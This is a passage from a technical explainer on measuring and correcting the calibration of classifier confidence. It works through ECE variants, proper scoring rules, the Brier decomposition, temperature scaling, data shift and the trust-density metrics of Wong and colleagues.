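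The lower figure measures error differently. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that smooth ECE tracks the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model calibrated. If that distance is $d$, smooth ECE lies between $d/2$ and $2\sqrt{d}$. This helps someone check whether the confidence values are close to calibrated ones. But a user who knew that answers at 0.51 were always right could separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and a smooth ECE of 0.06 does not show this.

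*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes another smoothed measure with the same name, which smooths the outcomes instead of the differences and uses a fixed width of 0.01. Readers therefore need to check which of these measures a paper uses.

Chatterjee and Barber avoid choosing either bins or a width. They sort the answers by confidence, multiply each answer's difference by that of its neighbour, and average the products:

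$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} (y_i - c_i)(y_{i+1} - c_{i+1})$$

Suppose two neighbouring answers each have confidence 0.9 and a 0.8 chance of being correct. For one answer, the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) averages 0.17, of which 0.16 is chance variation and 0.01 is the squared gap between 0.9 and 0.8. Chance affects the two answers independently, so it averages out when their differences are multiplied, and the average product is 0.01.

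On average, this estimate never exceeds the true squared ECE, but it can be too low if accuracy changes very abruptly with confidence. Chatterjee and Barber tested it on four models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using up to 10,000 reviews at a time. For all four models, the rank-based estimate was close to the reference value, a bias-corrected binned estimate on 50,000 reviews. Using ten bins worked well for only two of the models, and using one bin for every 20 reviews consistently gave estimates that were too high.

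### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives her a worse expected score.

Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she reports 1, it is 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery describe the same problem in forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature, where a score proportional to the stated probability density rewards overstating the density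 at the most likely values.

Squaring the difference solves the problem. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the squared penalty in 1950, and for right and wrong answers the Brier score is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for every class, so with two outcomes it is twice this figure. Gneiting and Raftery also reverse the sign, so higher is better.

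To see that the score is strictly proper, let $q$ be the true chance that an answer is right and $c$ the stated confidence. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on $c$, and $(c-q)^2$ is smallest only when $c = q$.

The log score is also strictly proper, with a penalty of $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a wrong answer's confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.999, its Brier penalty goes from 0.81 to almost 1, while its log penalty triples from 2.3 to 6.9. A single wrong answer with confidence 1 makes the average log penalty infinite. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores human forecasters with the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the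 log score.

### Splitting the Brier score

In the ten-answer example, the four right answers at 0.9 confidence have a penalty of 0.01 each, and the wrong one has a penalty of 0.81. At 0.6, the three right answers have a penalty of 0.16 each, and the two wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.05, so the Brier score, which is the average over the ten answers, is 0.205.

This number mixes several things, which a decomposition separates. Let group $k$ contain the $n_k$ answers with confidence $c_k$, let $a_k$ be their accuracy, and let $a$ be the accuracy overall. Then

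$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. Miscalibration is the squared version of ECE. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between the groups, and it lowers the score because such differences help a user choose among answers. For the ten answers, the terms are:

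- uncertainty: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21
- miscalibration: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0.005
- resolution: 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01

Together they give 0.21 + 0.005 − 0.01 = 0.205.

The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores across different sets of questions. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.0475, far better than the 0.205 for the ten answers, although its confidence never varies. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores in general are directly comparable only on the same questions. Forecasters often report a skill score instead, which is the improvement over a simple reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. With a constant confidence of 0.7 as the reference, the ten answers have a skill score of (0.21 − 0.205)/0.21, or about 0.02. Skill scores are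 not generally proper, although for the Brier score the advantage of misreporting becomes negligible over many forecasts.

The decomposition also gives another way to estimate calibration error. Changing the model's 0.9 to 0.8 would remove its miscalibration and lower its Brier score from 0.205 to 0.200, a difference exactly equal to the miscalibration term. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits the best available correction to part of the data, measures how much it improves the score on the rest, and takes that improvement as the calibration error. No single proper score works for ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, so the method uses one that varies with the model's prediction. An imperfect correction achieves only part of the possible improvement, so on average the method never overestimates the error.

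Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators of calibration error on 176 two-class classifiers. A real classifier's true calibration error is unknown, so they trained another model on each classifier's results to estimate how often the predicted event happens at each predicted probability, and then drew new outcomes from those estimates. The calibration error on the new data was therefore known, and it was 0.012 or less for half of the classifiers.

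Most estimators that used the same data for fitting and measuring overestimated ordinary ECE in 69% to 98% of trials. Versions of the new method did so in 13% to 34% of trials, but they tended to underestimate instead. The new method's typical estimate was 84% of the true ECE and 37% of the true squared error. A simple change to the old method, using 15 bins that each hold the same number of answers, was not significantly less accurate than the default version of V-ECE.

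### Why calibration and ranking are separate

The earlier model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its only gap between confidence and accuracy is |0.7 − 0.7|, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which comes entirely from the uncertainty term because the miscalibration and resolution terms are both zero.

AUROC measures how well a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. The constant model ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

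The original model has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 8 pairs, the right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, and each pair counts as 1. In 10 pairs, the confidences are tied (4 at 0.9 and 6 at 0.6), and each pair counts as half. In the other 3, the wrong answer has the higher confidence, and each pair counts as 0. The AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or about 0.62.

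The table compares these two models with two variations on the same ten answers.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | Log penalty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.609 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 in place of 0.9 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 if right, 0.4 if wrong | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.511 | 1.00 |

Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 is a simple case of recalibration, which corrects confidence scores using past results. It removes the calibration error without changing the order of the answers, so AUROC stays at 0.62. The model in the last row is the reverse of the constant model, with perfect ranking but the worst ECE of the four. It also has the best Brier score, because its resolution outweighs its miscalibration. Calibration and ranking are separate properties, so a good score on one does not imply a good score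 on the other.

A low ECE on its own is weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always returning its overall accuracy as its confidence. They still consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use, but which is more useful depends on the task. An editor with time to check three answers out of ten only needs confidence scores that rank the answers correctly, while a system that acts whenever the chance of error is below 5% needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

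### Calibration within subgroups

Because calibration is an average over answers, opposite errors can also cancel out between groups of people. Suppose a diagnostic model gives 1,000 patients a confidence of 0.8. It correctly diagnoses 738 of the 900 adults (82%) and 62 of the 100 children (62%). Overall it is right 80% of the time and its ECE is zero, but a doctor who treats only children would be relying on a confidence 18 percentage points too high. No choice of bins would reveal the problem, because the model gives every patient the same confidence.

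Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends the requirement to every group $g$ in a chosen collection:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c,\ \text{case in } g) = c$$

The groups can overlap, so one patient may belong to the groups for children, female patients and smokers. The groups can also contain things other than people, such as the long and short chains of reasoning that Fedorova and colleagues describe. The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection, so someone has to think of them in advance.

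*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures multicalibration error by computing ECE within each group, weighting it by the group's share of all cases, and taking the largest result. In the example, this gives 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 for the children and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for the adults. The weighting shrinks a large error in a small group, so a model can have a low multicalibration error and still be poorly calibrated for that group.

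The same paper proves that a learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ labelled examples to bring multicalibration error down to $\varepsilon$, ignoring slower-growing factors. Ordinary calibration needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore requires about 1,000 times as much data for multicalibration and about 100 times as much for ordinary calibration. Ordinary calibration needs less data because a constant prediction is enough, so the learner only has to estimate one average. With a demanding collection of groups, a constant prediction is no longer enough, and the learner has to estimate how the chance of the outcome varies from case to case.

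The higher sample requirement is for the worst case, and it applies when the number of groups may grow as the target error shrinks. With a fixed number of groups, the requirement returns to $1/\varepsilon^2$, because the learner can estimate a separate average for each combination of memberships. But ten overlapping groups create up to 1,024 combinations, so 100,000 labelled cases would leave fewer than 100 per combination on average. At a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone would typically shift the measured accuracy in each combination by about 4 percentage points.

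## Correcting confidence that does not match accuracy

In the ten-answer example, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 removed the calibration error. For a working model, a developer estimates the correction from answers already marked right or wrong and applies it to new ones. This takes little computation and often works well, but only while the new answers resemble the old ones. Developers can also change the training so that the network needs less correction.

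### Why networks become overconfident

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise the log penalty, which is $-\ln p$ if the classifier gives the correct class probability $p$. The log penalty is strictly proper, so accurate probabilities should score best. However, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that the penalty guarantees calibration only with unlimited data. A large network can fit a real, limited training set almost perfectly.

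If the photograph with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 is a training photograph of a fox, its fox probability of 0.665 gives a penalty of 0.41. Doubling the scores would raise the probability to 0.867 and lower the penalty to 0.14 without changing the answer. Once a network classifies every training photograph correctly, training can therefore keep lowering the penalty just by making the scores larger. Confidence near 1 is then accurate for the training photographs but too high for new ones, some of which the network gets wrong.

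In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's log loss on test photographs got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who keeps the most accurate version of a network may therefore keep one whose probabilities are worse than an earlier version's.

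*No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that larger scores increase ECE when a network is already overconfident and its accuracy does not improve, but can reduce ECE when the network is underconfident. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) doubt that overfitting is the full explanation, citing theoretical work on logistic regression in which calibration does not steadily worsen as the model gains parameters.

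### From overconfident to underconfident networks

Guo and colleagues investigated why older networks were well calibrated and newer ones were not. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an ECE of 0.049, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 0.165. When the researchers varied one feature at a time, ECE rose with more layers, wider layers, batch normalisation (which rescales values inside the network) and a weaker penalty on large weights. They did not claim to have shown why these features matter.

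Their result led many researchers to expect that more accurate networks would be less well calibrated. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers and found that this was no longer generally true. Some of the newest designs, including the Vision Transformer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the difference. For one older design, expanding that data from 1.3 million to 300 million images left the ECE after temperature scaling at 0.0185.

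Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate, with an ECE of 0.038.

Minderer and colleagues suspected that a network's design largely determines its calibration. Hekler and colleagues' results on medical images suggest that training matters too. After further training on four medical collections, the convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, were better calibrated than the transformers, regardless of generation. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt's ECE had unusually fallen as the images became more corrupted, but this did not happen on skin images. A developer therefore can't assume that a network that is underconfident on one kind of image will be underconfident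 on another.

### Corrections fitted after training

Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling adjust a network's output without changing the network itself. All three need held-out data (labelled examples that the network did not train on), because the network's confidence matches its accuracy better on training examples than on new ones. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 held-out images for CIFAR-100 and 25,000 for ImageNet.

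**Platt scaling** is for two classes. It takes the raw score $z$ for one class and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, by minimising the log penalty on the held-out data:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The result $q$ is the corrected probability of that class. The method fits only two numbers, so it needs little data, but it can only produce S-shaped corrections.

**Isotonic regression** chooses the correction with the smallest squared error, requiring only that corrected confidence never decreases as the original confidence rises. The usual algorithm sorts the held-out answers by confidence and marks each as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no value exceeds the next. If five answers in order of confidence have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the corrected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The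 method needs more data because a few right answers can produce complete certainty, as the last two do here.

**Temperature scaling** works with any number of classes and has only one number to fit. It divides every raw score by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the held-out data contain at least one error, the log penalty has a single lowest point as $T$ varies, so a simple search finds the best value.

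If the model makes no errors on the held-out data, the fitted temperature $T$ shrinks towards zero and every confidence goes to 1. This can easily happen with a small sample. For example, a model that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of making no errors on 50 answers. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T$ to be at least 1, which prevents the problem but would also stop the method from correcting an underconfident network such as ConvNeXt.

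The table gives some of Guo and colleagues' ECE results. Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to many classes by letting each class's raw score affect the adjusted scores of all classes.

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.255 |
| ResNet-50, bird photographs | 0.092 | 0.052 | 0.019 | 0.211 |
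| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.052 | 0.020 | failed to fit |
| DAN, news articles | 0.080 | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| TreeLSTM, film reviews (two classes) | 0.066 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters to fit, and it made calibration worse than no correction. Isotonic regression had a similar disadvantage because Guo and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each class. Hekler and colleagues used a version of isotonic regression that keeps the predicted class unchanged, and it beat temperature scaling for every network on ImageNet. Temperature scaling was more reliable on their medical datasets, most of which were much smaller.

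### One temperature for two groups of answers

In the ten-answer example, the model was right on four of five answers at 0.9 and three of five at 0.6. If each question has two possible answers, softmax depends only on the gap between the two raw scores. A confidence of $c$ corresponds to a gap of

$$z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

which is 2.197 for 0.9 and 1.386 for 0.8. Temperature scaling divides the gap by $T$, so lowering 0.9 to 0.8 takes a temperature of 2.197/1.386 = 1.585.

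The same temperature applies to the answers at 0.6, which were already calibrated. It reduces their gap from 0.405 to 0.256 and their confidence to 0.564. The ECE is now 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.564| = 0.018, down from 0.05. No single temperature calibrates both groups, because the first requires 1.585 and the second requires 1. Minimising the log penalty gives a compromise of about 1.54, with confidences of 0.81 and 0.57.

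A correction with two parameters can fit both groups. Platt's formula, applied to the gap with $a$ = 0.547 and $b$ = 0.184, gives exactly 0.8 and 0.6, and isotonic regression gives the same values. But these corrections fit the ten answers perfectly only because they are flexible enough to do so, and five answers per group are too few to show that 0.8 and 0.6 are the true rates.

With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence, because dividing the gaps between their logits by the same positive number keeps the gaps in order. The AUROC of the ten answers therefore stays at 0.62. With three or more classes, the order can change. For example, a prediction of (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) has higher confidence than one of (0.5, 0.49, 0.01), but at a temperature of 2 the first's top probability falls to 0.44 and the second's to 0.47.

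### Corrections made during training

Label smoothing changes the targets that the network trains on. Normally the correct class has a target of 1 and the others 0. With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $\lambda$, the correct class has a target of $1-\lambda+\lambda/K$ and every other class has $\lambda/K$. For ten classes and $\lambda$ = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the correct class's raw score exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, so widening the gap further no longer reduces the loss. However, the targets are the same for an easy photograph and a hard one, and developers choose $\lambda$ in advance instead of estimating it from errors.

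Focal loss keeps the usual targets but gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. If the correct class has probability $p$, the penalty is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

With $\gamma = 3$, the factor in front of the logarithm is 0.125 at $p = 0.5$ and only 0.001 at $p = 0.9$. Raising a probability from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore reduces the penalty by very little.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods using 420 models on eight tasks. Combining label smoothing with a reward for higher entropy gave the best uncorrected probabilities on changed data. For networks trained from scratch, this combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and half the ECE of ordinary training on two of them. When a correction was also applied after training, no training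 method was consistently better than the ordinary log penalty. *h-calibration* (2025) argues against changing training because it can reduce accuracy, but Roschewitz and colleagues found similar accuracy for all the methods they tried.

Jeonghwan Cheon and Se-Bum Paik of KAIST, a South Korean university, adjust a network's confidence before it sees any real data. Their preprint, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (2024), describes the method and experiments, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in April 2026, according to KAIST's *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"* (2026). A network with random starting weights often gives high confidence to some class before it has learned anything. The researchers therefore first train it on random noise in place of images, with randomly assigned labels. Because the noise doesn't predict the labels, the network gets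 the lowest average penalty by giving each class the same probability, which is 0.1 with ten classes. Its confidence is then near chance when training on real images begins.

The preprint tested networks of two to six layers on between 500 and 32,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the main comparison, ten six-layer networks trained only on images were overconfident. With the noise stage, average confidence did not differ significantly from accuracy (p = 0.43), and ECE was significantly lower (p < 0.001). The benefit appeared at every size tested and was largest for deep networks with little data. The noise stage also raised accuracy, but ECE remained lower when Cheon and Paik compared networks at equal accuracy. The noise stage also brought confidence closer to chance on photographs of house numbers, which the networks had not trained on.

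These networks are small, and the preprint includes no comparison between the noise stage and temperature scaling, the obvious alternative. KAIST's announcement connects the work to false statements by generative AI, but the preprint has no experiments on language models. Random starting weights also can't fully explain miscalibration, since networks that end up underconfident normally start from random weights too.

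### When the data change

A temperature corrects the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy on the held-out data. On harder inputs, accuracy may fall more than confidence does, and the old temperature then no longer fits. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial photographs, using 400 clear images per collection to fit the corrections. Calibration got worse as they added simulated cloud and other corruption, and temperature scaling could not make up for it. Another method roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

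A correction fitted before accuracy changes can also be worse than no correction. Suppose an underconfident model gives 0.8 to answers that are right 90% of the time, and recalibration raises the confidence to 0.9. If accuracy later falls to 75%, the corrected confidence is too high by 0.15, whereas the original would have been too high by only 0.05. Hekler and colleagues saw this with EVA, one of the newer networks, on corrupted ImageNet photographs. At the most severe of five corruption levels, temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.034.

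Some remedies prepare a model for changes in its data before they occur. Roschewitz and colleagues studied real changes, such as new mammography scanners and wildlife cameras in new places. For single networks, the most effective step was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the held-out data, about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration on changed data but often worsened it on familiar data. When three networks were averaged, the texture pictures often did harm, and correcting each network before averaging worked better. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) instead fits the correction to data from several sources, such as different hospitals. Roschewitz and colleagues consider such approaches impractical because developers rarely have data that cover the changes to come.

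The alternative is to refit the correction on recent cases. The developer has to choose how far back to go, because a small sample gives a noisy estimate of accuracy and a larger one may include cases from before the change.

An online correction updates after every outcome instead. Guo and colleagues cite 2016 work by Kuleshov and Ermon on this problem, which allows for inputs chosen by an adversary. With two classes, a simple version adjusts the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$ by

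$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta + \eta\,z\,(y-c)$$

where $z$ is the gap in raw scores, $c$ is the corrected confidence, $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Starting from $\beta$ = 1 with $\eta$ = 0.05, a wrong answer at 0.9 lowers $\beta$ by 0.099, and the next answer with the same gap has a confidence of 0.88. A right answer at 0.9 would have raised $\beta$ by only 0.011. If nine in ten such answers are right, these steps cancel out on average. A larger $\eta$ adapts faster but also reacts more to chance.

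Refitting and online correction both require knowing which answers were right. Users of a spam filter may report its mistakes within hours, while a hospital may wait years to learn which cancers a screening model missed.

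## Trust densities and the distribution of trust over many answers

Answers already marked right or wrong can show where a model's confidence was misplaced and how to correct it. In *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020) proposed scoring each answer by how well the model's confidence matched the result, then plotting the distribution of scores for all questions of one kind. They called this distribution a trust density.

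A trust density can help a developer find confident mistakes. Its average, which later studies often use to compare models, is a poorer measure because exaggerating a model's confidence can usually raise the average.

### Question-answer trust

The proposal assumes that people deserve less trust the more confident they are in a wrong answer and the more they hesitate over a right one. Wong and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which participants judged other people after learning how well those people had actually done. The participants thought less of overconfident people and avoided working with them, and they rated cautious people below confident ones. These experiments are about trust as an attitude, so they don't show that the same rules measure whether a model is trustworthy.

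Question-answer trust turns the premises into a score for one answer with confidence $c$:

$$Q = \begin{cases} c^{\alpha} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ (1-c)^{\beta} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The positive exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ adjust the reward for confidence in right answers and the penalty for confidence in wrong ones. Wong and colleagues set both to 1 in their experiments, as did most later studies. The score is then the confidence if the answer is right, and one minus the confidence if it is wrong.

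In the ten-answer example, the four right answers with confidence 0.9 have a trust of 0.9, and the three right answers with confidence 0.6 have a trust of 0.6. The two wrong answers with confidence 0.6 have a trust of 0.4, and the wrong answer with confidence 0.9 has a trust of 0.1. The mean trust is 0.63.

### Estimating a trust density

With a limited number of questions, a plot of trust scores is a set of separate points. Wong and colleagues smooth them by placing a small bell curve on each score and averaging the curves. Lee, Rahul and colleagues (2022), in *A deep learning model for burn depth classification using ultrasound imaging*, write out the formula. For $N$ questions with scores $Q_1, \dots, Q_N$, the density at a trust value $t$ is

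$$\rho(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{h\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(t-Q_i)^2}{2h^2}\right), \qquad h = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The width $h$ of each bell curve shrinks as the number of questions grows. Both papers set $\gamma$ to 0.5. Trust must lie between 0 and 1, so Wong and colleagues fold back any part of a curve that extends outside that range.

For the ten answers, $h$ is 0.16, which is so wide that the scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 merge into one slope rising towards 1, and the confident mistake has no peak of its own. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, $h$ would be 0.016 and the plot would have four clear peaks. A smooth density from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a model has no cluster of confident mistakes.

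A density also mixes right and wrong answers. A trust of 0.4 can come from a right answer with confidence 0.4 or a wrong one with confidence 0.6. In *Where Does Trust Break Down?*, Hryniowski, Wang and Wong (2020) therefore split the density into conditional trust densities, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. They scale each curve by its share of the answers, so the two add up to the original density. In the ten-answer example, the area under the curve would be 0.7 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones.

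### Averages for classes and pairs of classes

The trust spectrum is the list of mean trust scores for each class, such as "teapot" or "hammer". NetTrustScore combines them into one number:

$$T = \sum_z P(z)\,T(z)$$

Here $T(z)$ is the mean trust for class $z$ and $P(z)$ is the probability of that class. If $P(z)$ is the class's share of the test questions, NetTrustScore is the mean trust over all the questions, which is 0.63 for the ten answers.

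Studies do not always weight the classes this way. Lee and colleagues tested a network on 80 ultrasound images of one class of burn and 240 of all others. The network's mean trust was 0.85 for the smaller class and 0.95 for the larger. They reported a NetTrustScore of 0.90, which weights the two classes equally. Weighting by the number of images would have given 0.925. NetTrustScores are therefore comparable only if they use the same weights.

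Hryniowski and colleagues also introduced the trust matrix, a grid with a row for each true class and a column for each class the model can predict. Each cell contains the mean trust for one pair of true and predicted classes. The more common confusion matrix counts the answers in each cell but doesn't show how confident the model was in them.

In the trust matrix for the network ResNet-50, the cell for switches labelled "street sign" had low trust because the network made these mistakes with high confidence. The cell for water bottles labelled "laptop" had high trust because the network's confidence was low. Hryniowski and colleagues suggest collecting more training data for high-confidence mistakes and passing low-confidence ones to a second classifier. However, ResNet-50 made about 610 mistakes in this test, spread over all the pairs of classes, so some cells may contain very few images,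 and a cell's trust value could come from a single photograph.

### Four networks on ImageNet

Wong and colleagues tested four image classifiers on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, using the probability of the top class as the confidence. All four designs are now old, but the results are detailed enough to show how NetTrustScore works.

| Network | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
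|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 0.645 | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 0.661 | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.687 | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.756 | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |

The other three columns are enough to calculate the last one. ResNet-50's right answers have a mean trust of 0.887, and its wrong answers have a mean trust of 1 − 0.565 = 0.435, so its NetTrustScore is

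$$0.756 \times 0.887 + 0.244 \times 0.435 \approx 0.777$$

which matches the reported 0.776 apart from rounding.

NetTrustScore ranks the four networks in the same order as accuracy does, so choosing by either measure would have led to the same network. This is the case although The Next Web's *These new metrics help grade AI models' trustworthiness* (2020) says that question-answer trust is not about how many right predictions a model makes.

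The networks differ less in NetTrustScore than in accuracy. ResNet-50 is ahead of MobileNet-V1 by 11 percentage points in accuracy but only 6 in NetTrustScore. Wong and colleagues conclude that small, efficient networks are about as trustworthy as larger ones designed for accuracy. But much of this narrowing comes from how the score is defined, because it also assigns some trust to wrong answers. MobileNet-V1's wrong answers have a mean trust of 0.485 and its right answers 0.839, so correcting a typical wrong answer raises its trust by only about 0.35.

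NetTrustScore also does not show whether a model is overconfident. ResNet-50's average confidence over all its answers, calculated from the table, was 0.808, about 5 percentage points above its accuracy. By the same calculation, all four networks were overconfident, by between 5 and 8 points.

### What densities show that averages hide

MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2 had almost the same mean trust on photographs of hammers, but their trust densities differed. MobileNet-V2's scores were concentrated at both ends of the scale, while most of ShuffleNet-V2's were in the middle, with some near the top. MobileNet-V2's lowest scores are confident mistakes, which a cut-off on confidence would not catch, so a developer would want to look at those photographs. ShuffleNet-V2's middling scores come from answers with confidence near 0.5, which the developer could send to a person for checking.

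ResNet-50 had the best overall score, but its density for the "screen" class had two peaks, one of them at very low trust. Wong and colleagues suggest looking for what the images near the low-trust peak have in common, which could point to a fault in either the network or the labels.

ResNet-50 also did badly on "monitor", where Hryniowski and colleagues plotted trust separately for right and wrong answers. The right answers had one peak, in the middle of the scale. The wrong answers had two, one at very low trust and another that largely overlapped the peak for right answers. The researchers consider this overlap undesirable because it makes right and wrong answers hard to tell apart.

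That conclusion depends on where the overlap occurs. Near a trust of 0.5, right and wrong answers both have confidence near 0.5, so confidence cannot separate them. But if a model gave all its right answers a confidence of 0.9 and all its wrong answers 0.1, every answer would have a trust of 0.9. The two densities would overlap completely, even though confidence would separate right from wrong perfectly. If the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.9, the densities would be far apart, at 0.9 and 0.1, but confidence would not separate right from wrong. Plotting confidence separately for right and wrong answers avoids this problem.

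### Why mean trust rewards exaggeration

With both exponents set to 1, question-answer trust is one minus the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. As the rain forecast showed, that penalty rewards exaggeration, so the score is not proper. Suppose an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model reports confidence $c$. The expected trust is

$$pc + (1-p)(1-c) = (1-p) + (2p-1)c$$

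Expected trust is linear in $c$, so it is highest at a report of 1 when $p$ is above 0.5 and at a report of 0 when $p$ is below 0.5. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, an honest report of 0.8 has an expected trust of 0.68, while a report of 1 has an expected trust of 0.80.

With two possible outcomes, the score is the same as paying a forecaster the probability she assigned to the outcome that occurred. Both *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) and *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) use this payment as an example of an improper scoring rule.

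The ten answers show how much this matters.

| Confidence given | Mean trust | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.205 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 in place of 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0.58 | 0.210 | 0 |
| 1 for every answer | 0.70 | 0.300 | 0.30 |

If the model reports complete certainty in every answer, its mean trust rises from 0.63 to 0.70, although its Brier score becomes much worse. Correcting the model's overconfidence lowers mean trust to 0.60. A developer who used mean trust to decide whether to recalibrate this model would therefore wrongly decide against it.

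When every answer has a confidence of 1, mean trust equals accuracy. Setting every confidence to 1 would have lowered ResNet-50's score on ImageNet from 0.776 to 0.756, because with many classes even the model's top answer can be more likely wrong than right. Exaggerating in both directions would raise the score in that case, with confidence moved towards 1 for answers that are probably right and as low as possible for the rest.

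### Changing the exponents

Wong and colleagues suggest raising $\beta$ in medicine, where a confident wrong diagnosis can harm a patient. If $\alpha$ stays at 1, the expected trust is

$$pc + (1-p)(1-c)^{\beta}$$

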